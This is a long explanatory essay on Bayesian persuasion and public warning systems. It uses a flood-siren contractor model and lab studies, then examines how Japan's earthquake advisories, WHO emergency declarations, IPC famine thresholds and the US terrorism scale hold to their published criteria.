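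A contractor with the key always sounds the siren. Even if the official rule has no false alarms, the siren will go off in safe seasons as often as he has the key. The council puts up with a false-alarm rate of about 21%, so the box has to be in control at least 79% of the time. With base rate p and action threshold q, Lizzeri and colleagues' formula for this minimum is

(q − p) / (q(1 − p))

which is one minus the highest false-alarm rate the council will tolerate.

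| Share of seasons in which the box is in control | Best official false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Seasons with barriers up, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 21% | 250 |
| 90% | 12% | 21% | 250 |
| 79% | 0% | 21% | 250 |
| 75% | no rule works | at least 25% | 0 |

As the box weakens, the contractor compensates by removing false alarms from the official rule, and he loses nothing by doing so. Once there are none left to remove, he can no longer compensate, and if the box weakens any further, the council stops listening altogether. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever a sender can gain from persuasion, there is some base rate and some level of credibility at which a slight loss of credibility makes the sender's payoff drop suddenly, as the contractor's does here.

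The rarer the hazard, the less interference there can be before people stop believing the siren. If floods came once in a hundred seasons, the box would have to control the siren 96% of the time.

A weaker institution can even benefit the receiver. In the main example in "Persuasion via Weak Institutions", a head of state wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2 units) if it thinks a good economy is at least 75% likely, none if it thinks this is less than 25% likely, and a small one (1 unit) in between. With a fully independent central bank, the leader orders a vague report that leaves the firm believing a good economy is either 75% or 25% likely. The firm invests 1.5 units on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

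Now suppose the leader can rewrite the report one time in three. The vague report would no longer convince the firm to make the large investment, so she orders one that reveals the truth. Because she may have rewritten it, a favourable report means a 75% chance of a good economy, while an unfavourable one is certainly true. Average investment falls to 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If she could rewrite the report more than one time in three, she would do best to say nothing, and the firm would go back to its small investment and its profit of 1/4.

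The flood town gets no such benefit, because the council can only put up the barriers or not. The town's average expense is 5 in every row of the table.

### What a track record can enforce

A contractor who wants to be believed next season has a reason to be honest now. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) examines how far this incentive can replace a binding promise. In the model, a sender makes unenforceable claims to a series of receivers, each of whom cares only about her own decision but can see how accurate the earlier claims were.

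In the flood town, the council could respond to a false alarm by ignoring the siren for a while. The siren is believable only if the fees the contractor loses during that time are worth at least as much as the fee he gained from the false alarm. He then can't profit from false alarms, so over 1,000 seasons he nets the equivalent of 50 fees, as he would if he were honest, compared with 250 if he could bind himself to an alarm rule. An honest contractor earns a fee once in twenty seasons, so the council has to ignore him for at least twenty seasons to make him lose one fee. The town would have no warning of any floods in that time.

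Mistakes in the record make this worse, because the audience will sometimes punish an honest sender. In Best and Quigley's example, an online seller has good products a third of the time, and buyers buy only if they are at least 50% sure the product is good. With full commitment, he sells two times out of three. With only his reputation to keep him honest, his average payoff is equivalent to selling a third of the time if reviews are perfectly accurate. That falls to about 30% of the time if reviews are right 90% of the time, and to 22% if they are right 75% of the time.

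Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the full-commitment payoff only if the record is perfect and his best rule is a clean partition. The lifeboat service's cut-off is a clean partition, but a list of storms and closures isn't a perfect record, because it doesn't show whether a calm day followed a 25% forecast or a 5% forecast. The harbour master would also need a log of the forecasts.

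They also propose a solution they call a review aggregator. In the flood town, an auditor would keep the detailed record private and publish only a rating, good or bad. The rating stays good for many seasons, and then the auditor tests whether the contractor's alarms have matched his rule overall. If he fails, the rating turns bad for a fixed period, during which the council ignores him. The council must not know when the next test is due. If it could see the whole history, it would know when the contractor had false alarms left to use before the test, and it would distrust him then. Because it sees only the rating, it has to respond to his average behaviour. This brings the contractor arbitrarily close to his full-commitment payoff, and he is almost never punished. The later journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse summary statistics can support persuasion without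 lowering the persuader's payoff, where a fully public record often can't.

An even simpler check is to count the alarms. Lyu and Suen describe a 2022 model by Lin and Liu in which nobody can detect tampering as long as each message goes out as often as the rule said it would. Suppose the contractor announces that he will sound 250 alarms per 1,000 seasons, and the council checks only the total. He can't sound extra alarms without being caught. He could swap an alarm before a flood for one in a safe season, but he has no reason to, because he earns the same fee either way.

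This works only because he is completely indifferent. If the barriers were slightly easier to put up in dry weather, he would move his alarms from flood seasons to safe ones. A count can catch a sender who sounds too many alarms, but it would miss this change because the total would still be 250. The regional agency would pass the same test comfortably, because it loses a great deal if it moves an alarm away from a flood.

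Best and Quigley discuss a real rule of this type. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, made brokerages publish the distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and share prices began to react more strongly to them. Best and Quigley's model broadly predicts both changes, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the market at the time could explain part of the effect.

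Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, suggest limiting senders to rules that never make them send a message they like less than saying nothing. For example, a credit agency's best rule may make it expose bad borrowers who would have got a small loan if it had stayed silent. The contractor's siren already meets this condition. The barriers stay in the shed unless the siren sounds, so an all-clear never leaves him worse off than saying nothing. The limit doesn't help the town, because he would still rather sound the alarm every season.

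### An agency unsure of its credibility

Best and Quigley's receivers doubt the sender's honesty, while those in *Warning Against Recurring Risks* doubt the quality of the agency's information. Each warning affects both how member states respond now and how much they will trust the agency after comparing its warnings with what happened. The paper models Bayesian persuasion repeated over time, so it assumes commitment and examines how an agency would use it.

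An agency with a high reputation exaggerates threats more as its reputation falls, and one with a low reputation plays them down more as its reputation improves. Agencies in the middle range disclose fully, so the largest distortions should come just outside that range. An agency whose reputation is slowly recovering should therefore become less open before it becomes more open.

De Véricourt's *Warning against a pandemic* recounts accusations that the World Health Organization exaggerated the 2009 H1N1 influenza, supposedly to help the pharmaceutical industry, and played down Ebola in 2014. In early 2020 the organization declared an emergency over the coronavirus about a month after the outbreak began, and only after its director-general had met the Chinese president. De Véricourt notes that nobody has produced definitive evidence of a conflict of interest, and that the organization may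 have misread thin evidence.

The model fits the first two episodes if the organization's credibility was high in 2009 and low in 2014, but De Véricourt doesn't measure credibility at either date. Without such a measure, the model can fit an exaggerated, muted or accurate warning, so these cases offer it little support.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Lizzeri and colleagues tested their model on 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 sessions. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a public rule for what message to send for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. Depending on the group, the message followed the public rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, and the secret rule otherwise.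 In half the groups senders could lie, and in the other half they could only tell the truth or send a blank message. Each person played 25 rounds with changing partners.

The researchers measured how informative the senders' messages were by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they fully revealed the colour.

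| Chance that the public rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can't lie: predicted | Senders can't lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and those who had to tell the truth less so. Senders also gave in to the temptation to revise their rules secretly, much as the theory implies. In the 80% group that could lie, public rules scored 0.43 and secret revisions 0.02. Receivers seemed to anticipate this, and took little notice of how convincing the public rule looked when it had only a 20% chance of applying.

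The sizes of the effects are further from the theory's predictions. With full commitment, the ability to lie should make no difference, but the scores were 0.77 when senders couldn't lie and 0.34 when they could. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. Those who could lie promised too little honesty, and those who couldn't revealed everything when they could have gained by staying silent. People who run real warning systems may be better at this than the students in the experiment, but the results show that senders may not know how to use their power to commit.

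In the model, the minimum commitment for this game is 50%. The experiment tested commitment levels of 20% and 80%, so its results can't show whether trust collapses suddenly at the minimum, as in the theory, or fades gradually.

A reporter who wants to look well informed doesn't necessarily want to be accurate, and reputation did poorly at keeping reporters honest in another laboratory test. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, had reporters with private information send a message to an evaluator, who then used the true outcome to judge how well informed they were. Misreporting was pervasive, even in conditions where honesty could have been a stable strategy.

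### Audiences that have to learn the rule

An alarm can also fail when the sender is honest. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a cost-loss game, choosing each time whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 for some players and 25 for others. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Players saw that chance, advice on whether to pay, both, or neither, with 30 people in each of the eight groups. The advice always recommended the choice that was best on average, and the players knew this.

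When protection cost 75, the sensible default was to take the risk, so advice to pay worked as an alarm. Players who saw only the advice paid 62% of the time when advised to. Players who saw only the probability paid in 88% of the rounds when they should have, and those who saw both did so in 82%. The chances of a loss seem to have been spread evenly from zero to certainty, in which case an alarm was right about seven times in eight. A sender trying to persuade players to pay would have lowered the cut-off for an alarm until it was right only three times in four.

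When protection cost 25, the sensible default was to pay, so the all-clear was the surprising message. Players who saw only the advice followed the all-clear 68% of the time, while those who saw only the probability acted on it 94% of the time. Players therefore doubted bare advice to depart from the default, even when it told them not to spend money. When the advice matched the default, players followed it more often than they acted correctly on the probabilities.

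Wrong forecasts explain part of the difference. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds of following a message to abandon the default by roughly 9% for players who saw only advice, and by roughly 5% for those who saw the probability. In a follow-up study with the higher cost, telling some players exactly how the advice was worked out did little to make up for not seeing the probability. A sender who publishes her rule shouldn't assume that her audience will believe each alarm as the theory predicts.

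Players in that game at least knew that the advice was sound. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who know nothing about the rule and have to learn it by comparing past messages with what happened. They find that the sender is likely to lose more from this when there are more kinds of message and when the receiver is closer to indifference. The contractor's siren has only two messages, which should limit the loss, but it leaves the council exactly indifferent, which should increase it.

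Suppose the council checks what share of past alarms came before a flood, and puts up the barriers only if it is at least 20%. The share will sometimes fall below 20% by chance, even if the contractor has always followed his rule.

| True chance of flood after an alarm | Chance that the council wrongly ignores the siren after 20 alarms | After 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the contractor's best rule) | 41% | 46% |
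| 25% | 23% | 10% |
| 44% (the town's own engineer) | under 1% | almost zero |

More experience doesn't help the contractor, because when the true chance is exactly 20%, the observed share is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, however long the record is. If the siren is right slightly more often than that, trust in it grows with the record. Probine and colleagues applied their method to an example about safety alerts. The rules they found used fewer signals than the standard solution and made people's best actions more distinct.

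Learning also takes time. The contractor's siren sounds in a quarter of seasons, so the council would need about 80 seasons to see 20 alarms. If floods came once in a hundred seasons, it would need about 400.

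## Do published alert criteria bind the agencies that write them?

The flood council would need decades to learn the contractor's rule from experience. Real warning agencies usually publish a criterion in advance, so their audiences don't have to learn it that way. But a published criterion doesn't commit an agency that alone judges when the criterion is met.

### Japan's earthquake advisories

The Nankai Trough is a boundary between tectonic plates off Japan's Pacific coast. According to an Associated Press explainer (2024), the Japan Meteorological Agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake there within 30 years at 70 to 80%. *Start of Nankai Trough Earthquake Information* (Shimoyama, Fukuyama and colleagues, 2021) describes an older alert system, which followed a 1978 law, covered the eastern end of the trough and relied on predicting the earthquake. The system that replaced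 it in 2019 makes no prediction and instead relies on the fact that a large earthquake makes an even larger one nearby more likely for a few days.

The agency set out the rule in *Start of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* (2019). An earthquake in the monitored area with a preliminary magnitude of 6.8 or more opens an investigation. A panel of outside experts then meets, and the agency announces the result no sooner than two hours after the earthquake. The result depends on the moment magnitude, which is more accurate but takes longer to work out. The agency issues its higher advisory for an earthquake of 8.0 or more on the plate boundary, and its lower one for any other earthquake of 7.0 or more in the monitored area. Otherwise, it announces that the investigation is over. The investigation starts at 6.8 because the first estimate is rough and the agency doesn't want to miss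 a 7.0.

The agency also issues the lower advisory if its instruments show the plates slipping slowly in an unusual way. This trigger has no numerical threshold and takes more judgement to establish. The other triggers leave little to decide during an event. The agency even published the text of each notice in 2019, with blanks for the time, place and magnitude.

The system's first real test came on 8 August 2024, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu at 4:42 p.m. According to the agency's account, *The First Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* (2024), the investigation opened at 5:00, the panel met at 5:30, and the lower advisory went out at 7:15. The moment magnitude was 7.0, exactly the trigger value. The advisory (2024) reported that of 1,437 earthquakes of that size around the world since 1904, six had been followed within seven days by one of about magnitude 8 or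 more in the same area, which the agency described as roughly one in several hundred.

By the agency's own figures, more than 99% of such advisories will be false alarms. They still carry some information, because a 75% chance over 30 years is about 0.09% in an average week, and the advisory raised that probability nearly fivefold. The table gives the equivalent figures for the higher advisory and for a similar system further north.

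| Advisory | Trigger (moment magnitude) | Past earthquakes of that size | Followed by a great earthquake within 7 days | Implied false-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai Trough, lower | 7.0 | 1,437 | 6 | 99.6% |
| Nankai Trough, higher | 8.0 | 103 | 7 | 93% |
| Hokkaido–Sanriku | 7.0 | 1,477 | 17 | 98.8% |

These ratios depend on how the agency counts. The northern figure includes any great earthquake within 500 km of the first one, while the Nankai figure counts only those in the same area, which probably explains most of the difference between 17 and 6. In March 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office widened the set of past earthquakes it used and raised its estimates from 0.4% to 1% for the lower Nankai advisory and from 7% to 10% for the higher one, according to the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (2026). The probability that receivers should attach to an alarm can therefore change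 even when its trigger stays the same.

Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance justifies only very minor precautions, and the government asks for roughly that. The Associated Press' *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reports that, after the second northern advisory, officials told residents to check their shelters, evacuation routes and emergency food while carrying on with daily life. The agency therefore appears to warn honestly, despite its very high false-alarm ratio.

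Some responses in August 2024 were more expensive, including the closure of at least one beach in Wakayama. A Cabinet Office review (2024), which surveyed local governments and businesses, found that too few people had known about the system and some had been unsure how to respond. The government promised prompt joint press conferences, and Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) describes plans for fuller guidance on what to do. These reforms dealt with how the government explains an advisory and what it asks of people, not with what triggers one.

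The agency has also kept to its trigger when that meant issuing no advisory. On 13 January 2025 it opened a second investigation after a magnitude 6.9 earthquake. The moment magnitude was 6.7, and within two and a half hours the agency announced that the investigation was over. Its press release (2025) printed other institutes' estimates beside its own, all between 6.7 and 6.9. Anyone who suspected the agency of avoiding another disruptive advisory could see that no institute had put the earthquake at 7.0.

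The government's plan also fixes how long the alarm lasts. The period of special attention is 168 hours, rounded up to the next full hour. The Cabinet Office (2024) followed this rule and announced the period's end at 5:00 p.m. on 15 August, a week after the earthquake.

The northern system, which started in December 2022, covers the trenches off Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast. An earthquake outside the danger zone also counts if the estimated length of the fault that moved is greater than the distance to the zone. For a moment magnitude of 7.4, that length is about 71 km. An earthquake of that size struck off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December 2025, and the agency issued its first advisory under the system (2025) at 2:00 a.m. The agency put the chance of a great earthquake within a week at about one in a hundred. It added that earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or above often occur without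 an advisory, so the rule misses many of the events it is meant for.

Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025) reported that the advisory expired after a week. No great earthquake had come. On 20 April 2026 another large earthquake met the criterion, and the agency issued a second advisory the same evening. An agency free to choose might have hesitated to issue another advisory four months after a false alarm. The local newspaper Tokai Shimpo (2026) reported a survey by the coastal city of Rikuzentakata in which 90% of respondents wanted the advisories to continue, although 31% had done nothing in response to the second one.

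The agency also doesn't control the criteria, which are part of national plans adopted by the Central Disaster Management Council, a government body under the prime minister. When an earthquake strikes, the agency measures it and applies the plan, and it can't change the threshold at that point.

### The World Health Organization's emergencies

The International Health Regulations set out the rights and duties of 196 states over health risks that cross borders (World Health Organization, 2025, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*). Under the Regulations' "decision instrument", a government that detects an outbreak must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions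 on travel or trade.

These questions contain no numbers, and they govern only what governments report. The organization's own alarm is the declaration of an international emergency, which the Regulations define as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general decides whether an event qualifies, and must consider the advice of a committee of outside experts but doesn't have to follow it. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox, although nine committee members opposed doing so and six supported it.

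The World Health Organization's alert criteria leave it a lot of discretion. ESMT Berlin's *Death defying decisions* summarizes a case study that compared the organization's response to the West African Ebola outbreak with that of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The charity declared an emergency in March 2014 and the organization in August, although they had nearly the same expertise and data. The charity looked at the particular circumstances of the region, while the organization compared the outbreak with past ones of similar size elsewhere. The case study suggests that the organization also weighed the economic damage a mistaken declaration could do.

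Médecins Sans Frontières wasn't applying the Regulations, so the five-month gap doesn't prove that the World Health Organization (WHO) broke its own rule. But the outbreak had already spread from Guinea to Liberia in March, and a declaration then would have fitted the definition at least as well as the one in August. Because the definition fits both dates, outsiders can't use it to judge whether the WHO was late.

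The same thing happened with the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The expert committee advised against a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019, and supported one in July 2019. After the second of those meetings, its chair argued that a declaration would bring no added benefit. That may have been true, but benefit isn't part of the definition. The committee was judging whether a declaration would help instead of whether the event met the criterion, which was its formal task.

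The World Health Organization declared eight international public health emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and the disease was real in each case. Critics called the 2009 influenza declaration exaggerated because the disease turned out milder than the alarm had implied. But the definition doesn't specify how severe an emergency must be, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for these declarations.

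The latest amendments, in force for most member states since September 2025, add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". Think Global Health traces this to COVID-19, when the Regulations did not define a pandemic and the organization and its members were slow to respond. The new level applies to a communicable disease that needs rapid coordinated action and that is spreading widely between and within countries, overwhelming health systems, and seriously disrupting societies and economies, or is at high risk of doing so. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, points out that the amendments give the organization no new powers. The amendments also add no numerical thresholds, and the director-general still makes the decision.

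### The famine thresholds

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is a system that United Nations agencies, aid groups and governments share for grading hunger in five phases. Its technical manual classifies an area as being in famine when it meets three conditions:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height
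- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease

In an area with half a million people, the last condition means 100 deaths a day. Someone who reserves the word "famine" for cases like this will rarely use it wrongly, but many people have to die before it applies. An estimated 258,000 people died in Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012, and by most accounts about half of them died before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011.

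The IPC has earlier alarms than a famine classification, including the "crisis" and "emergency" phases and formal findings that an area is at risk of famine. Governments and donors can act on any of these. A delay in classifying famine does the most harm when they wait for that classification, because its threshold then becomes their threshold for acting.

Analysts can use some judgement in applying the thresholds. They may classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if the data clearly meet two of the three conditions and they can reasonably infer the third. National working groups, which often include the government, usually do the first analysis. The Famine Review Committee, a separate group of independent experts, examines any possible famine.

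The IPC's Famine Review Committee has rejected alarms as well as confirmed them. In March 2024 the IPC projected that famine would begin in northern Gaza by May. The US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network later concluded that the area had possibly reached famine in April. The committee reviewed that analysis in June and found too little evidence to support it. Critics saw the March projection as a false alarm. The IPC's defenders replied that more food had reached the north after the warning, as a warning is meant to bring about. Because a projection can change what people do, it can't be judged only by whether it came true.

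In August 2025 the committee confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, with reasonable evidence. Israel's government rejected the finding. It said the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%, and that recorded deaths were far below the required rate. The IPC replied that the 15% cut-off was already in its guidance and applies to a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm. On deaths, it argued that the health system had collapsed and that many people were dying at home without a record.

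The IPC has the better case on the first point, because it applied an existing alternative test. The objection about deaths is stronger. The analysts inferred the death rate from other evidence, so the finding depended on their judgement about how many deaths the records had missed. Their rules allow this, but they had the weakest data for the hardest of the three conditions to meet.

Sudan's government disputed the finding of famine in the Zamzam displacement camp in August 2024, and in December it suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of unreliable reporting. The war did limit analysts' access to the area. The committee stood by the finding, and the IPC soon reported famine in more places. A government that refuses to cooperate can't stop the committee from publishing.

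The Famine Early Warning Systems Network was less well protected from political pressure. In December 2024 it warned of famine in the far north of Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel objected that the warning relied on an outdated population figure, and the network withdrew it within days. The objection was serious, since all the rates depend on how many people remain in an area. But the American government funded the network and was also a party to the dispute, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the network was correcting a mistake or giving in.

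### The colour-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of a terrorist attack, running from green (low) to red (severe). Under the presidential directive that created it, officials had to consider whether a threat was credible, corroborated, and specific or imminent, and how serious the consequences might be. The directive described the choice of colour as a qualitative judgement and did not specify for the public what evidence would raise the level from yellow to orange. The attorney general chose the colour until 2003, when the secretary of homeland security took over. Most of the evidence was secret.

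The level never fell below yellow, so the two lowest colours gave people no information. Officials raised it to orange for the whole country five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and no attack in the United States followed. On a simple count, all five were false alarms. But the extra security may have deterred attackers, and people without access to the intelligence couldn't distinguish a deterred attack from one that was never planned.

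Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in his 2009 memoir *The Test of Our Times* that senior colleagues pressed him to raise the national terrorism threat level just before the 2004 presidential election. He saw no good reason to raise it and wondered whether their motive was political. Others involved denied that it was. The level stayed the same, but if he had agreed to raise it, the public couldn't have told whether the alarm was political or genuine, because there was no published criterion.

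A government task force reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the scale and at worst didn't trust it. In April 2011 the department replaced the scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The department now issues an alert when there is a credible threat, tells the public what it can about the threat, and gives an end date, instead of keeping a colour permanently in force. Officials still decide whether to issue an alert by judging secret evidence, but they have to justify extending it past its end date. Under the old scale, the threat level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the scale was abolished.

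### What makes a written rule hold

A measurable trigger constrains an agency most when outsiders can measure the same thing. Several institutes calculate an earthquake's magnitude independently, so a Japanese official who reported a 7.0 as a 6.9 would soon have to explain the difference. The famine thresholds are just as precise on paper, but in a war there may be only one limited set of data. Any disagreement is then about the measurements rather than the threshold, and the threshold constrains the analysts less than it seems to.

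Separating the people who decide from the people who bear the consequences also helps bind an agency to its criteria, provided the first group has the final say. The Famine Review Committee can publish a finding that a government rejects. The World Health Organization's committee only gives advice, so the director-general can use its opinion to justify his decision when it suits him and override it otherwise. In Japan, the council adopts the criterion, the panel assesses the earthquake, and the agency issues the notice.

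Publishing the evidence matters most when no alarm sounds, because a list of past alarms leaves those occasions out. The Japanese agency's announcement in January 2025 gave the reading that had fallen short of the threshold. Under the American scale, people saw the level go up and down but never saw the threats that officials had decided to disregard.

None of the four systems has a formal penalty for breaking its own rule. An agency that breaks its rule loses trust only if people can see that it did, so this feature depends on the other three. Outside pressure can also discourage an agency from following its rule. An agency funded by a government with a stake in the decision may lose more by issuing a justified warning than by withdrawing it.

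We can't tell from four cases how much each feature contributes, since the Japanese system has nearly all of them and the American scale had almost none. The Japanese record is also a fairly easy test. The agency gains nothing from an extra advisory and asks for little when it issues one, so it has much less reason to cheat than the contractor did. The famine analysts have faced stronger pressure. Their rule has mostly held against governments that wanted silence, but its thresholds are so strict that the alarm often comes after many people have died.

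## How can one public warning serve people with different action thresholds?

People who know the published criterion for an alarm still differ in their willingness to act on it, because protection is a greater burden for some than for others. So far, the flood town's only receiver has been the council, which has one action threshold. Suppose the warnings now go to individual households, which can move their belongings to safety before a flood.

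Every household would lose 100 in a flood. Sixty percent of households have an upper floor, and moving everything upstairs costs them 10. The other 40% live on one floor and have to rent storage for 40. The first group, the ready households, has a threshold of 10%, and the second, the reluctant households, has a threshold of 40%.

### An alarm that one group ignores

A siren gives everyone who hears it the same posterior. If an alarm means a 10% chance of flood, the ready households are just willing to act and the reluctant ones ignore it. If it means 40%, the reluctant households are just willing to act, but the ready ones save an average of 30 each time they act. The contractor could leave the council just willing to act, but the sender can't do that to both groups with a single posterior.

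Suppose the contractor now earns a fee for each household that moves its belongings. As before, he knows for certain whether a flood is coming and must follow his announced rule. If the base rate is 5%, he can sound an alarm in half of all seasons when that alarm means a 10% chance of flooding. Six in ten households act on it, so an average of 30% act each season. An alarm that means a 40% chance would get every household to act, but he could sound it in only one season in eight, for an average of 12.5%. He therefore designs the alarm for the households that act at 10%. Kolotilin (2011), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, calls this a trade-off between quantity and quality, because a sender who raises the alarm more often makes each alarm less likely to persuade.

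If only 10% of households were ready to act at the lower threshold, a siren built for them would get 5% of all households to act on average, while one built for the reluctant households would get 12.5%, so the contractor would choose the second. When the base rate is below both thresholds, the contractor switches to the second siren once the share of ready households falls below the lower threshold divided by the higher one, which is 25% here.

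The same numbers apply to a contractor who faces a single household and doesn't know its threshold. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the household is ready, an alarm that means 10% has a 60% chance of working, so he makes the same choice. A sender who wants as much action as possible on average faces the same problem with a crowd whose thresholds are known as with one person whose threshold is unknown.

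### What a second level adds

Now suppose floods come in 20% of seasons. The ready households would act every season without a siren, so the contractor already gets 60% participation. A siren that indicates a 40% chance of flooding would sound in half of all seasons and get everyone to act. But when it was silent, the ready households would know that no flood was coming and would not act, so average participation would be only 50%.

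He does better with two alert levels. The upper level means a 40% chance of flood and applies in a third of seasons. The lower level means a 10% chance and applies in the other two-thirds, so the weighted average is 20%, which must equal the overall chance of flood. The ready households, 60% of the total, act at both levels, and the reluctant ones act only at the upper level. The average share of households that act is therefore 60% × 2/3 + 100% × 1/3, or about 73%.

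| Base rate | Share of households that are ready | Aim at the ready only | One alarm for everyone | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | not possible |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 12.5% | not possible |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 73% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

The last three columns give the average share of households that act. Using only the two levels 10% and 40% is impossible at a base rate of 5%, because both are above it. The graph of the contractor's payoff now has two steps. Its concave closure consists of one line from zero to the first step and another from there to the second, and the base rate determines which line applies.

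The contractor deliberately issues the lower warning level before a third of floods, because households that are ready to act on a small risk would take no precautions if that level were an all-clear. The American terrorism scale also gave no all-clear, since it never fell below yellow, but officials afraid of missing an attack would have avoided green anyway.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) labels each public message by the set of people who act on it. In the river town, that set is nobody, the ready households or everybody. The contractor never needs more than two of these messages in the same plan. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, recall the general rule that the best plan needs no more messages than there are states of the world. A yes-or-no hazard has two states, so two warning levels are enough however many groups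 are listening.

A five-colour scale must therefore have some other basis, such as graded evidence about the hazard. Agencies usually divide this evidence into ordered bands, as Japan does with its two earthquake advisories. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2025) study senders who have to use such bands. The restriction can leave a sender worse off, because the best unrestricted rule may choose labels at random or give the same label to forecasts that aren't adjacent.

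### Publishing the probability

An honest sender can largely solve this problem by publishing the probability itself, which each household can compare with its own threshold. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) shows that full disclosure of what the sender knows gives receivers with every threshold the highest payoff they can get from that information. A graded scale does nearly as well if its steps fall near people's actual thresholds. A scale with four steps works like four sirens of different sensitivity, and each household needs only the one that matches its own threshold.

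A sender who wants people to act would usually blur part of the forecast. The lifeboat service from the earlier example has a forecast equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%. Suppose each skipper decides whether to stay in port, and their thresholds also range from 0 to 40%. The most common threshold is 20%, and the number of skippers falls evenly towards both ends. If the service publishes the forecast every morning, half the skippers stay in port on average. If it publishes nothing, every skipper assumes the average risk of 20%, and again half stay in port.

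The service's best rule is to publish the exact forecast when it is below about 9% and otherwise issue a single alarm. It issues the alarm on 77% of mornings, when the average chance of a storm is 24.5%, and the alarm keeps 70% of skippers in port. Averaged over all mornings, 55% stay in. Between 10% and 20%, each extra percentage point persuades more skippers than the last, so the service gains by spreading their beliefs apart in that range. Above 20%, each extra point persuades fewer, so the service gains by averaging the high forecasts.

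In the 2022 journal version of "Censorship as Optimal Persuasion", Kolotilin and colleagues prove that this kind of rule, which reveals low values and lumps high ones together, is best for every possible distribution of forecasts if and only if the distribution of the audience's thresholds has a single peak. The river households' thresholds form two clusters, so the result doesn't show that the rule is best for them.

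Kolotilin and colleagues also find that a sender does best to reveal less to a more willing audience. If every skipper's threshold were halved, all of them would stay in port at a 20% risk, and the service would do best to publish nothing. If higher thresholds were instead steadily more common, up to a maximum of 40%, most skippers would be hard to persuade, and the service would do best to publish every forecast. On average, a third of skippers would then stay in, compared with a quarter if it published nothing. Publishing probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a sender is honest, because a persuader with a reluctant audience would publish them too.

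In the skippers' example, because the alarm blurs the high forecasts, the 30% of skippers with thresholds above 24.5% go to sea on every alarm morning, even when the service's forecast is 40% and all of them would have stayed in port had they known it.

The sender can treat a person who sometimes acts at a 15% risk and sometimes only at 30% like a crowd with different thresholds. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) shows that this kind of censoring rule remains optimal when receivers respond with noise, provided the sender wants the same action whatever the facts.

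### Audiences with their own evidence

People can also differ in what they know. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a receiver who has evidence that the sender can't observe. Their example is an online shop that recommends products of uncertain quality, but the same setup applies to storm warnings.

Suppose that a storm's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that residents should leave the coast if they expect a severity of at least 0.75. The warning service knows the severity and wants everyone to leave. If residents had no evidence of their own, the service would tell them to leave whenever the severity was above 0.5. But each resident also looks at the sea and sees a bad sign with a probability equal to the severity. The service's best rule then has a surprising shape:

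| Severity of the storm | Message | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.45 | All-clear | Nobody |
| 0.45 to 0.66 | Vague warning | Those who saw a bad sign |
| 0.66 to 0.88 | Firm warning | Everyone |
| Above 0.88 | Vague warning | Those who saw a bad sign |

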